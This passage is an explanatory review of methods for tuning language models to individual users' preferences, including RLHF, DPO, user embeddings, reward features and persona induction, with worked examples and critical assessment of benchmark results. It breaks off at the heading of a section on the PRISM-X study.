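# Personalised preference tuning of language models for recommendation and advice: methods, evidence and limits

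## How a language model is tuned to a person's preferences

Personalised preference tuning uses what a person has said, chosen or rated to adapt a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, so that its recommendations and advice suit that person. Developers already tune nearly every chatbot on human preferences, but they usually pool many people's judgements to produce one model for everyone. Pooling loses differences between people's preferences, which personalisation tries to recover.

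OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, prints two replies to the same request for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. The reply without memory, which is roughly what a new user would get, suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown, food from the hawker centres and perhaps a day on the beaches of Sentosa. The reply with memory draws on earlier chats in which the user mentioned wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a liking for quiet dinners. It gives a whole day to the bird park and the Night Safari, keeps midday for cooling off, recommends restaurants with reservations over hawker stalls on the first night, and advises skipping Sentosa. OpenAI chose this example and judged the second reply better itself, without reporting what any traveller thought.

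In the Singapore case, the user's history changes what the assistant recommends. In other cases it may change only how the assistant explains something. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two users who ask about genetic editing. One gets efficacy figures and a note on off-target effects, while the other gets a comparison to a smart eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe. The survey's other example is more worrying. Two users ask what happens after death, and one gets an account of how brain activity ceases while the other gets Jesus's promise in the Gospel of John. Here the substance of the answer depends on who is asking, and no tuning method can settle whether it should.

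### What a system can learn about a user

The most direct evidence of people's preferences is what they say they want, such as "I'm vegetarian" or an instruction never to mention a certain person again. A stated preference can convey a constraint that would take many clicks to infer, and the user can read it back and correct it. But people state only the preferences that occur to them, and they rarely say when those preferences apply. Guan and colleagues point out that someone may want professional answers to technical questions and empathy in casual conversation, yet most of the research they survey treats a stated preference as constant. Stated preferences can also become outdated. OpenAI describes a user who once asked about dinner in Singapore and still gets suggestions for Singapore takeaways after returning home to California.

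Judging outputs takes less effort from the user, who picks the better of two replies without having to explain why. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a student who owes a professor an assignment. One reply suggests apologising and proposing a new date, the other amounts to "just say you were busy", and the first is chosen. The choice doesn't show how much better the reply was, or whether its tone, length or sample letter decided it. Several choices together narrow this down. Guan and colleagues' imagined user picks practical tips over a history of Japan, then speaking exercises over Aristotle, so it is a fair guess that this user prefers practical answers. Even then, the user has judged the advice before trying it.

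Behavioural data, such as clicks, purchases, photographs and time spent, is plentiful and requires no extra effort from the user. A system can infer a revealed preference from this data, but the inference can go badly wrong because an accurate record of an action can omit the motive. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), a Google vice-president's announcement of the personalised version of its Gemini assistant, mentions a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course because they love their son, who plays golf, and not because they love the sport. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the examples of heavy metal tickets bought as a birthday gift and the first book of a series that the buyer returned the next day.

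People's stated preferences often conflict with their behaviour, and critics of personalisation conclude that preferences are too unstable to train on. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, replies that communication style and level of expertise are fairly stable, while urgency and tolerance for risk should shift with the situation. That seems right, but it is a problem for personalised advice, since a financial adviser needs to know a client's tolerance for risk more than their preferred tone.

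### From comparisons to a reward model

To train on comparisons, a developer has to turn "this person preferred reply a to reply b" into something a computer can optimise. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice that is far older than language models. It assumes that every reply y to a request x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring a to b depends on the two scores:

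P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows if people perceive each score with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so that they sometimes pick the reply they generally like less.

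The predicted choice between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every reply to a request would not change the predicted choices. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether the better of two replies was good.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and they train it to make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

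−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where a is the reply that the person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward model then stands in for the people. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers, then collects comparisons between its replies and fits the reward model to them. After that the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so as to raise

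average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model it started from, and KL measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

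### Direct preference optimisation, with numbers

RLHF works, but it needs several models and a constant supply of fresh text during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. The RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the score in terms of the model:

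r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same request, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

−log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) )

There is no separate reward model left to train. The language model's own probabilities, relative to the reference, act as the scores.

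As an example of one update, suppose a user asks for help with a trip to Japan and the model can give only two replies, practical tips (*a*) or a cultural history (*b*). The reference model gives *a* with probability 0.27 and *b* with probability 0.73, so the log-odds of *a* are about −1. The user prefers *a*, and β is 0.1.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the margin (the expression inside σ) is 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is −β · σ(−margin) = −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. A step size of 20 therefore raises the log-odds by 1, from −1 to 0, and the probability of the practical reply to 0.50. The margin is now 0.1 and the loss is 0.644. A second step on the same comparison is slightly smaller, because σ(−margin) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.475. It raises the log-odds by 0.95 and the probability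 of the practical reply to 0.72.

The factor σ(−margin) weights each comparison. The weight is high when the model's implicit scores strongly favour the wrong response (0.88 at a margin of −2), and it shrinks towards zero as the model gets the pair right. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can cause a language model to degenerate. With the weight, DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning method at summaries and single-turn dialogue, and did better at controlling sentiment, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

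Outside the toy case, all of a model's replies share its billions of parameters, so a training step that favours practical tips about Japan also shifts its answers to other requests. This is how a handful of choices can generalise. Training a real model also has no natural stopping point. If a user always prefers a to b, the loss keeps falling as the probability of b goes to zero, so anyone who tunes on one person's few comparisons has to limit the training, for example by stopping early.

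### Where the user comes in

These formulas have no term for the user. The score r(x, y) depends only on the request and the reply, so the same standard applies to every user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the personalised score as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The goal is then to find the way of answering that scores highest for each user. Methods differ mainly in where they introduce u.

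Pooled tuning trains one shared model on everyone's ratings. Each person's ratings change the model very slightly, and the change applies to all users, so the model is never tuned to one person's preferences.

A developer can instead give each user some weights of their own. These might form an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, or a user embedding, which is a short list of learned numbers that represents the person. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor, so hardware no longer rules out this approach. Scarce data is a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from, and many methods draw on data from groups of similar users.

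A system can also use a personal reward after training, either to choose among finished replies or to steer the text as the model produces it. Guan and colleagues describe a simple form in which a user has a stance between −1 and 1 on each of several qualities, each reply has a rating on the same qualities, and the personal score is the sum of the products. For example, a user with a stance of 0.9 on practicality and −0.4 on technical depth might ask about blockchain. A reply about cryptographic hashing, rated 0.2 on practicality and 0.9 on technical depth, scores −0.18. A reply that compares a blockchain to a shared notebook, rated 0.8 and 0.2, scores 0.64, so the system sends that one. The language model itself does not change. This method requires extra computation on every request, and any flaw in the reward directly affects the choice.

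The remaining method, context-based personalisation, uses the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system puts a profile, some remembered facts or a few past conversations before the user's message, and the model takes it all as input.

The big assistants mostly personalise their answers through the prompt. ChatGPT summarises past chats in the background and keeps the summary up to date. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as sources. Gemini searches a user's mail, photos and history when a request calls for it. Venkatachary writes that this data can exceed the model's million-token window by orders of magnitude, so Google first selects and condenses it, a step it calls "context packing". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's memory as a list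 of short files, sorted by topic, that the user can read, edit or delete. None of the three companies describes training weights for a single account.

A new fact in the prompt takes effect from the next message, and a user can delete a sentence from the prompt but not a small change to an adapter. Gârbacea lists two drawbacks of prompts: long histories need summaries that lose detail, and a prompt changes surface behaviour more readily than reasoning. Gârbacea expects hybrid systems that use prompts for the immediate context and trained weights for lasting tastes.

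Companies also train their shared models on data pooled from many users. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off. Google trains on prompts and replies but not directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. Woodward, discussing a licence plate that Gemini found in a photo, says "we don't train our systems to learn your license plate number", only to find it on request. The shared weights therefore hold a general skill of using personal facts, while the prompt supplies the facts themselves. If training has taught that skill badly, every user gets the same fault.

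### The case against the average user

Gârbacea's position paper gives the fullest recent argument for personalised tuning. Gârbacea argues that pooled tuning optimises for an "average user" who may not exist, and treats disagreement between people as noise. In the paper's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and a model trained on the average will favour directness.

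By the formulas above, a reward model that fits those labels exactly scores direct answers higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. Suppose the reference model uses both styles equally often and β is 0.1. Under the exact solution, the odds of a direct answer are then 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the style preferred by 60% of annotators appears in 98% of answers. With β at 1, it would appear in 60%. The minority style's share therefore depends on β, which engineers choose for quite different reasons.

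The losses also grow with each added preference. If people split 60 to 40 on formality, on detail and on directness, and the three are independent, a model that always sides with the majority fully suits only 22% of them. That majority is also a majority of annotators. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that these workers' judgements become the "human preferences" of alignment, and Gârbacea adds that the datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people.

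Some of the paper's supporting claims are weaker. An aggregated reward model can distinguish unanimous annotators from evenly split ones, contrary to what Gârbacea writes, because unanimity produces a large gap in scores and an even split produces none. It cannot distinguish people with firm and opposite tastes from people who do not care, and only the first group could gain from personalisation. Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that the theorem does not formally carry over to reward models. The empirical gain the paper cites, 15 to 30% on a benchmark called LaMP, comes from scoring outputs against text and labels that users had already produced, so it is evidence of better imitation of the user's record rather than better advice.

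This argument applies most strongly to a model that has no information about who is asking. If the prompt includes a user profile, a single model trained on pooled preferences can give different people different answers, and its success depends on how well it uses the profile. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority tastes without making the majority worse off, but this is true only when what the system infers about people is correct. When an inference is wrong, as with the parent at the golf course, the average answer would be better.

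Critics also object that a profile good enough to tailor advice to someone could also be used to manipulate them. Gârbacea answers that imposing majority norms on everybody is manipulation too. That stretches the word "manipulation", since a bland default does not exploit anyone's particular weakness. The paper's practical proposal is stronger. It would let models adapt style, tone and level of expertise freely, but would put safeguards around value-laden topics and keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. Separately, other writers reject preferences as the tuning target altogether.

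### Liking, trusting, following and being better off

Gârbacea responds to the objection that pooled models are good enough because most users are satisfied. Gârbacea argues that satisfied users may still not be getting the best service, because people who have never had a better adviser have nothing to compare theirs with. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to personalised models, since a user who is delighted with a tailored answer has not seen the alternative either.

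Studies of personalised advice measure at least four outcomes and often use one as a proxy for another. A rating or a choice between two replies records whether the person liked a response, seconds after reading it. Trust in the adviser carries over from one answer to the next, so a run of agreeable replies can make a bad one more credible. Following the advice comes later, when the person books the hotel, sells the shares or has the difficult conversation. Whether the person ends up better off depends on how things turn out compared with how they would have gone otherwise.

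Liking advice, following it and benefiting from it do not always go together. A traveller may enjoy reading a wildlife itinerary but never leave the hotel, and many people have benefited from advice they resented. Greater trust and compliance make good advice more useful, but they also make bad advice more harmful.

Preference tuning uses only information about which replies people like. The Bradley-Terry score estimates which reply someone will pick, and no term in the RLHF or DPO objective covers what happens after they read it. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory are narrower still, measuring whether a reply recalls the right facts, respects the user's preferences and takes account of the current date. A meal plan for a vegetarian passes if it contains no meat, whether or not anybody likes it, cooks it or eats better as a result. Testing whether advice helps requires either weeks of follow-up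 and a comparison group that got different advice, or an independent standard, such as whether an investment suits the investor's circumstances.

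## Predicting one person's choices from few comparisons

An assistant that tailors advice to someone has to predict what that person will like. Researchers test this by hiding some of a person's choices, fitting a reward model to the rest, and measuring how often the model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one in the hidden choices. Random guessing would score about 50%. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods this way on three datasets.

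Only one of the datasets, Reddit TL;DR, records the choices of real people. Paid workers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the study kept the five who had rated the most. In P-SOUPS, GPT-4 played six users with assigned preferences, such as for concise or detailed answers, and for friendly or unfriendly ones. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models took the place of users. Simulated users can label any number of comparisons, but unlike people, they give the same answer every time.

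The amount of disagreement between users also varies widely across datasets. At least one user dissented on 49% of the comparisons in TL;DR and 87% in Personal-LLM. In P-SOUPS, at least one dissented on every comparison, because the designers deliberately gave the users opposing preferences.

### From one model per person to one vector per person

The simplest personal method trains a separate reward model for each person on that person's comparisons alone. This would be hard to beat with unlimited data, but it is inefficient when data is limited, because every model has to relearn what nearly everybody wants, such as a summary that matches the post.

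Other methods share what they learn across people. One trains a single reward model with an identifier, such as "user 3", in front of each request, and the model learns what that identifier implies during training. A user embedding serves the same purpose but can represent more about each person, because training can adjust its numbers directly. The model processes the embedding like a few extra words at the start of the prompt.

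Variational preference learning (VPL) computes the numbers that represent a person from their past comparisons instead of storing them. An encoder network turns several comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden code z, and a second network scores replies using a code drawn from that distribution. Training makes the recorded choices likely and penalises distributions that differ greatly from a standard normal distribution, so the code should carry only what helps to predict choices. The model needs no further training for a new user, only some of their comparisons.

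Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small separate network to adapt to individual users. The network receives numerical summaries of one user's comparisons, some with the user's choice and some without, and learns to predict the missing choices. After training on enough users, it can do this for a new user without changing its weights.

Retrieval is a cruder method. The three past comparisons whose requests most resemble the new one are added to the prompt of an ordinary language model, which then predicts which reply this person would prefer. The last two of the eight, a pooled reward model and an existing reward model used without further training, are non-personalised baselines.

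### A loss with a personal and a general part

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, designed the user embeddings that Dong and colleagues tested. Each embedding is a sum:

e(u) = e₀ + o(u)

Here e₀ is the same for everybody and o(u) is the offset for user u. In another version, each embedding is a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors (10 or 100 in the experiments), which suits a large user base where many people have similar tastes. If a user has also described themselves in words, that description goes into the prompt alongside the embedding.

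Training uses every comparison twice. Let r(x, y, u) be the score of reply y for user u, and r(x, y, 0) the score that the same model gives with the generic embedding e₀. When user u prefers a to b, the loss is

−α log σ( r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u) ) − (1 − α) log σ( r(x, a, 0) − r(x, b, 0) )

The first term rewards predicting this user's choice, and the second rewards predicting the same choice without information about who made it. Since the second term covers everybody's choices, e₀ comes to represent the common taste, and o(u) only has to capture how the user differs from it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 reduces the method to pooled training. For a new user with no offset, the model uses e₀ alone, so its predictions are roughly those of the pooled model.

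The same loss can tune a language model directly, which gives personalised DPO. As in ordinary DPO, a log ratio between the tuned model and the reference model takes the place of the score, and the user now appears in the tuned model:

r(x, y, u) = β log( π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) )

The normalising term cancels as before, because both replies answer the same request from the same user.

Li and colleagues took ten workers from the TL;DR data and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After personalised DPO, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success because they maximise the reward of someone who always picks the shorter text. This is mathematically correct, but no summary in the training data was empty, and a real person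 who likes short summaries still wants some text to read.

On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, personalised DPO won 62 to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, even though both models had the user's profile in the prompt. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because GPT-4o judged the replies while playing the user, there were only 76 samples, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. *PRISM-X* (2026) later tested personalised models with real PRISM participants.

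### What the comparison found

These are the shares of choices that each method predicted correctly, in per cent, with the largest training set that Dong and colleagues used for each dataset:

| Method | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Pooled reward model | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| User identifier in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
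| Retrieval of past choices | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| GPO | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| One reward model per person | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| User embeddings with the two-part loss | 88 | 68 | 86 |

User embeddings performed best on all three datasets. The paper highlights their 36-point lead over the bare identifier on P-SOUPS. When users disagree on nearly everything, a pooled model can do no better than chance, and adding an identifier to the prompt evidently wasn't enough to tell them apart.

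The methods differed much less on the real raters of TL;DR. User embeddings beat the pooled model by 4 points, and no other method beat the existing reward model, which used none of these raters' choices.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a method works for the people who could gain most from personalisation. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, user embeddings 57%, and a separate model for this user 71%. The method with the best average was therefore clearly less accurate for this user than the simplest personal method. GPO reached 81% for the same user but fell below 50% for two others.

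For each of the eight users in Personal-LLM, VPL's accuracy equals the pooled model's to two decimal places. Unless someone copied a row by mistake, VPL's predictions probably did not depend on its code for the user.

### Fitting the sample instead of the person

A few choices are consistent with many different tastes. Suppose a system considers 1,000 independent explanations of what someone likes, each with a one-half chance of predicting any given choice correctly. A single explanation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten choices perfectly, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of the thousand does. Any explanation that did would still predict the person's next choice no better than chance.

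A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in a small sample and so predicts new cases badly. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights can express far more than 1,000 explanations of a person's choices.

In some cases, training on the raters' own choices made prediction worse. With 1,000 training comparisons from TL;DR, separate models for each rater predicted 56% of new choices correctly and the pooled model predicted 59%, while the existing reward model predicted 65% without this training.

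Dong and colleagues also tested new users in Personal-LLM, for whom the methods had only 30, 100 or 300 comparisons:

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new user | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Reward model of the most similar existing user | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| GPO | 83 | 85 | 85 |

With 100 comparisons, GPO matched the 85% accuracy of a personal model trained on the full dataset. Ordinary further training made predictions worse at every size. But GPO's success may not carry over to other datasets. On P-SOUPS, where users have opposing preferences, it never exceeded 51%, even for users in its training data.

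### Reward features

One defence against overfitting is to give each person very few adjustable numbers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this at Google DeepMind. A shared network rates each reply on d features, and a person's score for the reply is a weighted sum of the ratings:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) · f₁(x, y) + … + w_d(u) · f_d(x, y)

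Training on many people's comparisons finds the features that best explain their choices and a set of weights for each person. These weights resemble the stances on practicality and technical depth that Guan and colleagues describe, except that nobody chooses or names the features. For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the weights change. Learning these weights is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that can work with small samples.

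Suppose two users ask whether to accept a job in another city, and each reply is scored on two features that happen to correspond to thoroughness and reassurance. Reply *a* scores 0.9 on thoroughness and 0.2 on reassurance, and reply *b* scores 0.3 and 0.8.

| User | Weights | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Chance of choosing *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 and 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 71% |
| Omar | 0.5 and 2 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 29% |

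A pooled model with the average weights, 1.25 and 1.25, gives both replies the same score, so its predictions are no better than chance. With the personal weights, predicting that each user will choose the reply with the higher score is correct 71% of the time.

A newcomer starts from the average weights and chooses *b*. One training step with a step size of 1 moves each weight by half the difference between the two replies on that feature. The weights become 0.95 and 1.55, and the predicted chance of *b* rises from 50% to 59%. More choices refine the estimate if the pairs vary. If the thorough reply is always less reassuring by the same amount, it is impossible to tell from any number of choices whether the person likes thoroughness or dislikes reassurance.

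Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated newcomers, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from a newcomer, the method predicted about 70% of that newcomer's choices. A more flexible version of the personal part did poorly with ten comparisons, probably because it had too many parameters to fit. Adjusting the last layer of an ordinary pooled model didn't help either, which suggests that the shared features must come from training that distinguishes between people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten comparisons in the prompt, did no better than chance.

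The paper also proves a bound on prediction error. More comparisons from the same people reduce only part of the error. The part that comes from differences between people shrinks only when more people take part. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when a rater is drawn anew for each one. Following this literally would leave almost no data for fitting any one person's weights, but the bound is still a reason not to rely on as few as five raters, however many comparisons each one makes.

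### Better starting points

A new user's starting weights matter most when there is little data to correct them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to train these starting weights. Its reward model is a weighted sum of two functions shared across users. For each user in turn, training adjusts the weights in a single step on a tenth of that user's comparisons and measures the error on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared functions to reduce the error that remains after that step. Users whose choices the model predicts badly count for more, so that training doesn't mainly fit the majority who are easier to predict.

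The gains on real people are small. In PRISM, with 1,287 users and about six conversations each, a pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices and the meta-learned model 64.9%. The paper's best figure, 65.3%, comes from a newer underlying reward model that the pooled baseline didn't have. GPO, VPL and the other personal methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, so none beat pooling. On TL;DR, with 100 comparisons from each training rater, the meta-learned model led the pooled one by one point. Meta-learning the starting point did help, though, since accuracy on PRISM fell to about 63% without it, below the pooled model.

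Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, investigated why past choices in the prompt help so little. They trained reward models to use a user's earlier comparisons as context, then swapped the labels in those comparisons, so that chosen replies appeared as rejected and rejected replies as chosen. The context now described someone with the opposite tastes, yet the models kept 86% of their correct predictions.

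The models did make some use of the context. On one dataset, it raised a model's accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics of earlier questions, which is overfitting again, but in a model that many users share.

Their remedy is test-time training, which writes each past choice into a small set of temporary weights W before the model scores anything:

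W ← W + η · v · (k_a − k_b)ᵀ

The vectors k_a and k_b are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction linked to higher reward, and η is the step size. After the update, new replies score higher if they resemble the chosen ones and lower if they resemble the rejected ones. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the update always depends on which reply the user preferred. On the same dataset, the method predicted 75% of new choices, compared with 70% for the meta-learned model and 50% for a pooled one. Its lead was smaller on the other two datasets. All the users were simulated, and the models had at most about a billion parameters.

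### Personas inferred from choices

A system can also turn someone's choices into a written description. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, start from 5 to 15 comparisons. A language model guesses the reason for each choice, and the method discards any reasoning that leads to the wrong prediction. The method then keeps whichever of ten sets of surviving explanations best predicts held-back choices by the same user. The language model condenses that set into a persona, which goes into a prompt with a few informative past choices.

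Checking an explanation against held-back choices is the right precaution, but a weak one with so few choices. If the method holds back five, an explanation no better than chance has a 1 in 32 chance of predicting them all. If the method tries ten such explanations, the chance that at least one passes is about 27%.

The tests used choices made by 89 real test users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters correctly predicted 57% of choices from the replies alone and 62% when also given the persona and past choices. A pooled reward model fine-tuned on data from the site reached 71% with no personal information. The comparison was uneven because the reward model had far more training data, but adding personas raised its accuracy only to 72%, a gain well within the margin of error.

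Users can read and correct a persona, which they can't do with an embedding, but it may not contain much about them. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether personas matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. The largest model's personas were a strong match in 56% of cases, compared with 46 to 47% when the persona belonged to a random other user, so a good deal of the text would fit almost anyone.

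Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, need only one comparison at a time because they don't try to identify the person who made it. They ask a language model who might prefer the chosen reply and who might prefer the rejected one. For example, someone asks whether brownies are all right for a school cake drive. The chosen reply says yes, which suits a person who values simplicity. The rejected reply adds advice on packing them individually, which suits a practical person who wants the logistics covered. Training a model with DPO on comparisons with these personas attached teaches it to follow a description, and users can then supply their own. Ten people who did so found the replies better personalised than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. The method avoids needing more data from each person by inventing reasons for the choices, so it can't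 discover a taste that the user hasn't put into words.

Many users never compare two replies but do leave texts they have written. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats one user's texts as liked and other users' texts as disliked. On its own, this would train the model to avoid whatever other people do well, such as writing a headline that fits the article. The method therefore reduces the penalty by an estimate of what the user has in common with everyone else. It reproduced the words of users' own texts better than the methods it was compared with, which, like the benchmark result Gârbacea cites, is evidence of imitation.

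### How much newer models change

Dong and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023, and attribute the failure of retrieval to its size. Larger models do make better use of past choices, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did on Chatbot Arena, but the benefit doesn't always grow with model size. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 68% of the Arena choices without personal information and 66% with it, though Ryan and colleagues think it may have been trained on the Arena data. On PRISM, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.8% with personal information.

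Better models have also raised the standard personal methods must beat. Cai and colleagues' pooled model, built on a reward model from the Llama 3.1 generation, predicted 68% of choices on TL;DR, the same as the best personal method with Llama 2. The raters and training sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the large advantages of personal tuning in these studies all come from simulated users, and on real people's choices a well-trained pooled model comes close to the best personal method.

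### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues offer a good explanation for why personal methods gain 37 points on one dataset and almost nothing on another. A pooled model already predicts some share of a person's choices, and personalisation can only add to that share. Inconsistency sets an upper limit, because if someone would reverse a tenth of their choices on another day, no model can predict them all. Dong and colleagues call the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and this upper limit the room for personalisation.

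Personalisation has a lot of room to improve predictions on P-SOUPS but little on TL;DR. On P-SOUPS, pooling users' data predicts 49% of choices correctly, and the simulated users are perfectly consistent. On TL;DR, a majority vote among the raters matches an individual rater's choice in 81 to 87% of cases. Dong and colleagues assume that people repeat at most about 90% of their choices, which would leave 3 to 9 percentage points to gain.

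Both numbers are uncertain. The 90% is an assumption, informed by the reliability of survey answers, because nobody asked the raters to repeat a comparison. The majority presumably includes the rater's own vote, which inflates the agreement. If five people rated each pair at random, each would still agree with the majority 69% of the time. The trained pooled model predicted only 64% of choices on TL;DR, far fewer than the majority vote did. Much of what it missed was probably shared taste, which a better pooled model could learn without any information about individuals.

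*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure how consistent people's preferences are. Ten people compared chatbot replies to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Consistency was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but consistency was well below 90% even for clear preferences.

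With an agreement rate of 68%, the highest accuracy a model could reach is between 68% and 80%, depending on how uncertainty is spread across comparisons. If someone picks *a* with probability p on each occasion, the two occasions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always predicts the likelier choice is right with probability p, when p is above one half. At p = 0.8 the agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so a perfect model would reach 80% if every comparison were equally uncertain. It would reach only 68% if some choices were certain and the rest were 50/50.

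The same calculation for clear preferences gives an accuracy ceiling between 74% and 85%. The paper's reward model predicts 73% of them. It uses each user's stored memories but applies the same twelve weights to everyone, so fitting the weights to each person might add between 1 and 12 points. A language model acting as judge with the same memories predicted only 60%, which suggests that learning how people in general want their information used is more urgent than fitting weights to individuals.

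### What personal reward models lose

A reward model tuned to one person's taste can get worse at judgements that shouldn't depend on taste. Dong and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is known to be better, for example because it refuses a dangerous request or contains correct reasoning. They further trained a reward model that already did well on each dataset in turn. In the paper's summary, they report a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax".

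The detailed results, in per cent correct, point to a different culprit:

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92 | 84 |
| One per person, Personal-LLM | 88 | 83 |
| Pooled, Personal-LLM | 83 | 75 |
| One per person, P-SOUPS | 82 | 77 |
| Pooled, P-SOUPS | 70 | 58 |

The pooled models' scores fell more than the personal models' on both datasets. Among the personal models, the only 20-point drop was on ordinary chat, after training on P-SOUPS. After training on TL;DR, the personal models' safety and reasoning scores barely changed. The damage therefore seems to come from further training on preferences unrelated to safety or correctness. Contradictory labels from several users appear to make it worse, a problem that separate models avoid because each is trained on one person's consistent labels.

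The losses still matter for personal advice, because an assistant that selects replies with the personal P-SOUPS model would choose the unsafe reply in 18% of the safety pairs, up from 8%, for a user who had only asked for a certain style. Barreto and colleagues point out that a model built from reward features could include hand-made features for safety and factual accuracy. A developer could then fix the weights on those features so that a user's choices change only the other weights.

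## PRISM-X: 530 people judge models tuned on their own ratings

*PRISM-X* tested whether people prefer the replies of a model tuned on their own ratings. In September 2025, 530 people who had supplied ratings two years earlier compared their tuned model with other models, without knowing which was which. This tests personalisation directly, whereas predicting which reply someone will choose is useful only if it leads to a model whose replies they like better.

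### The ratings from 2023

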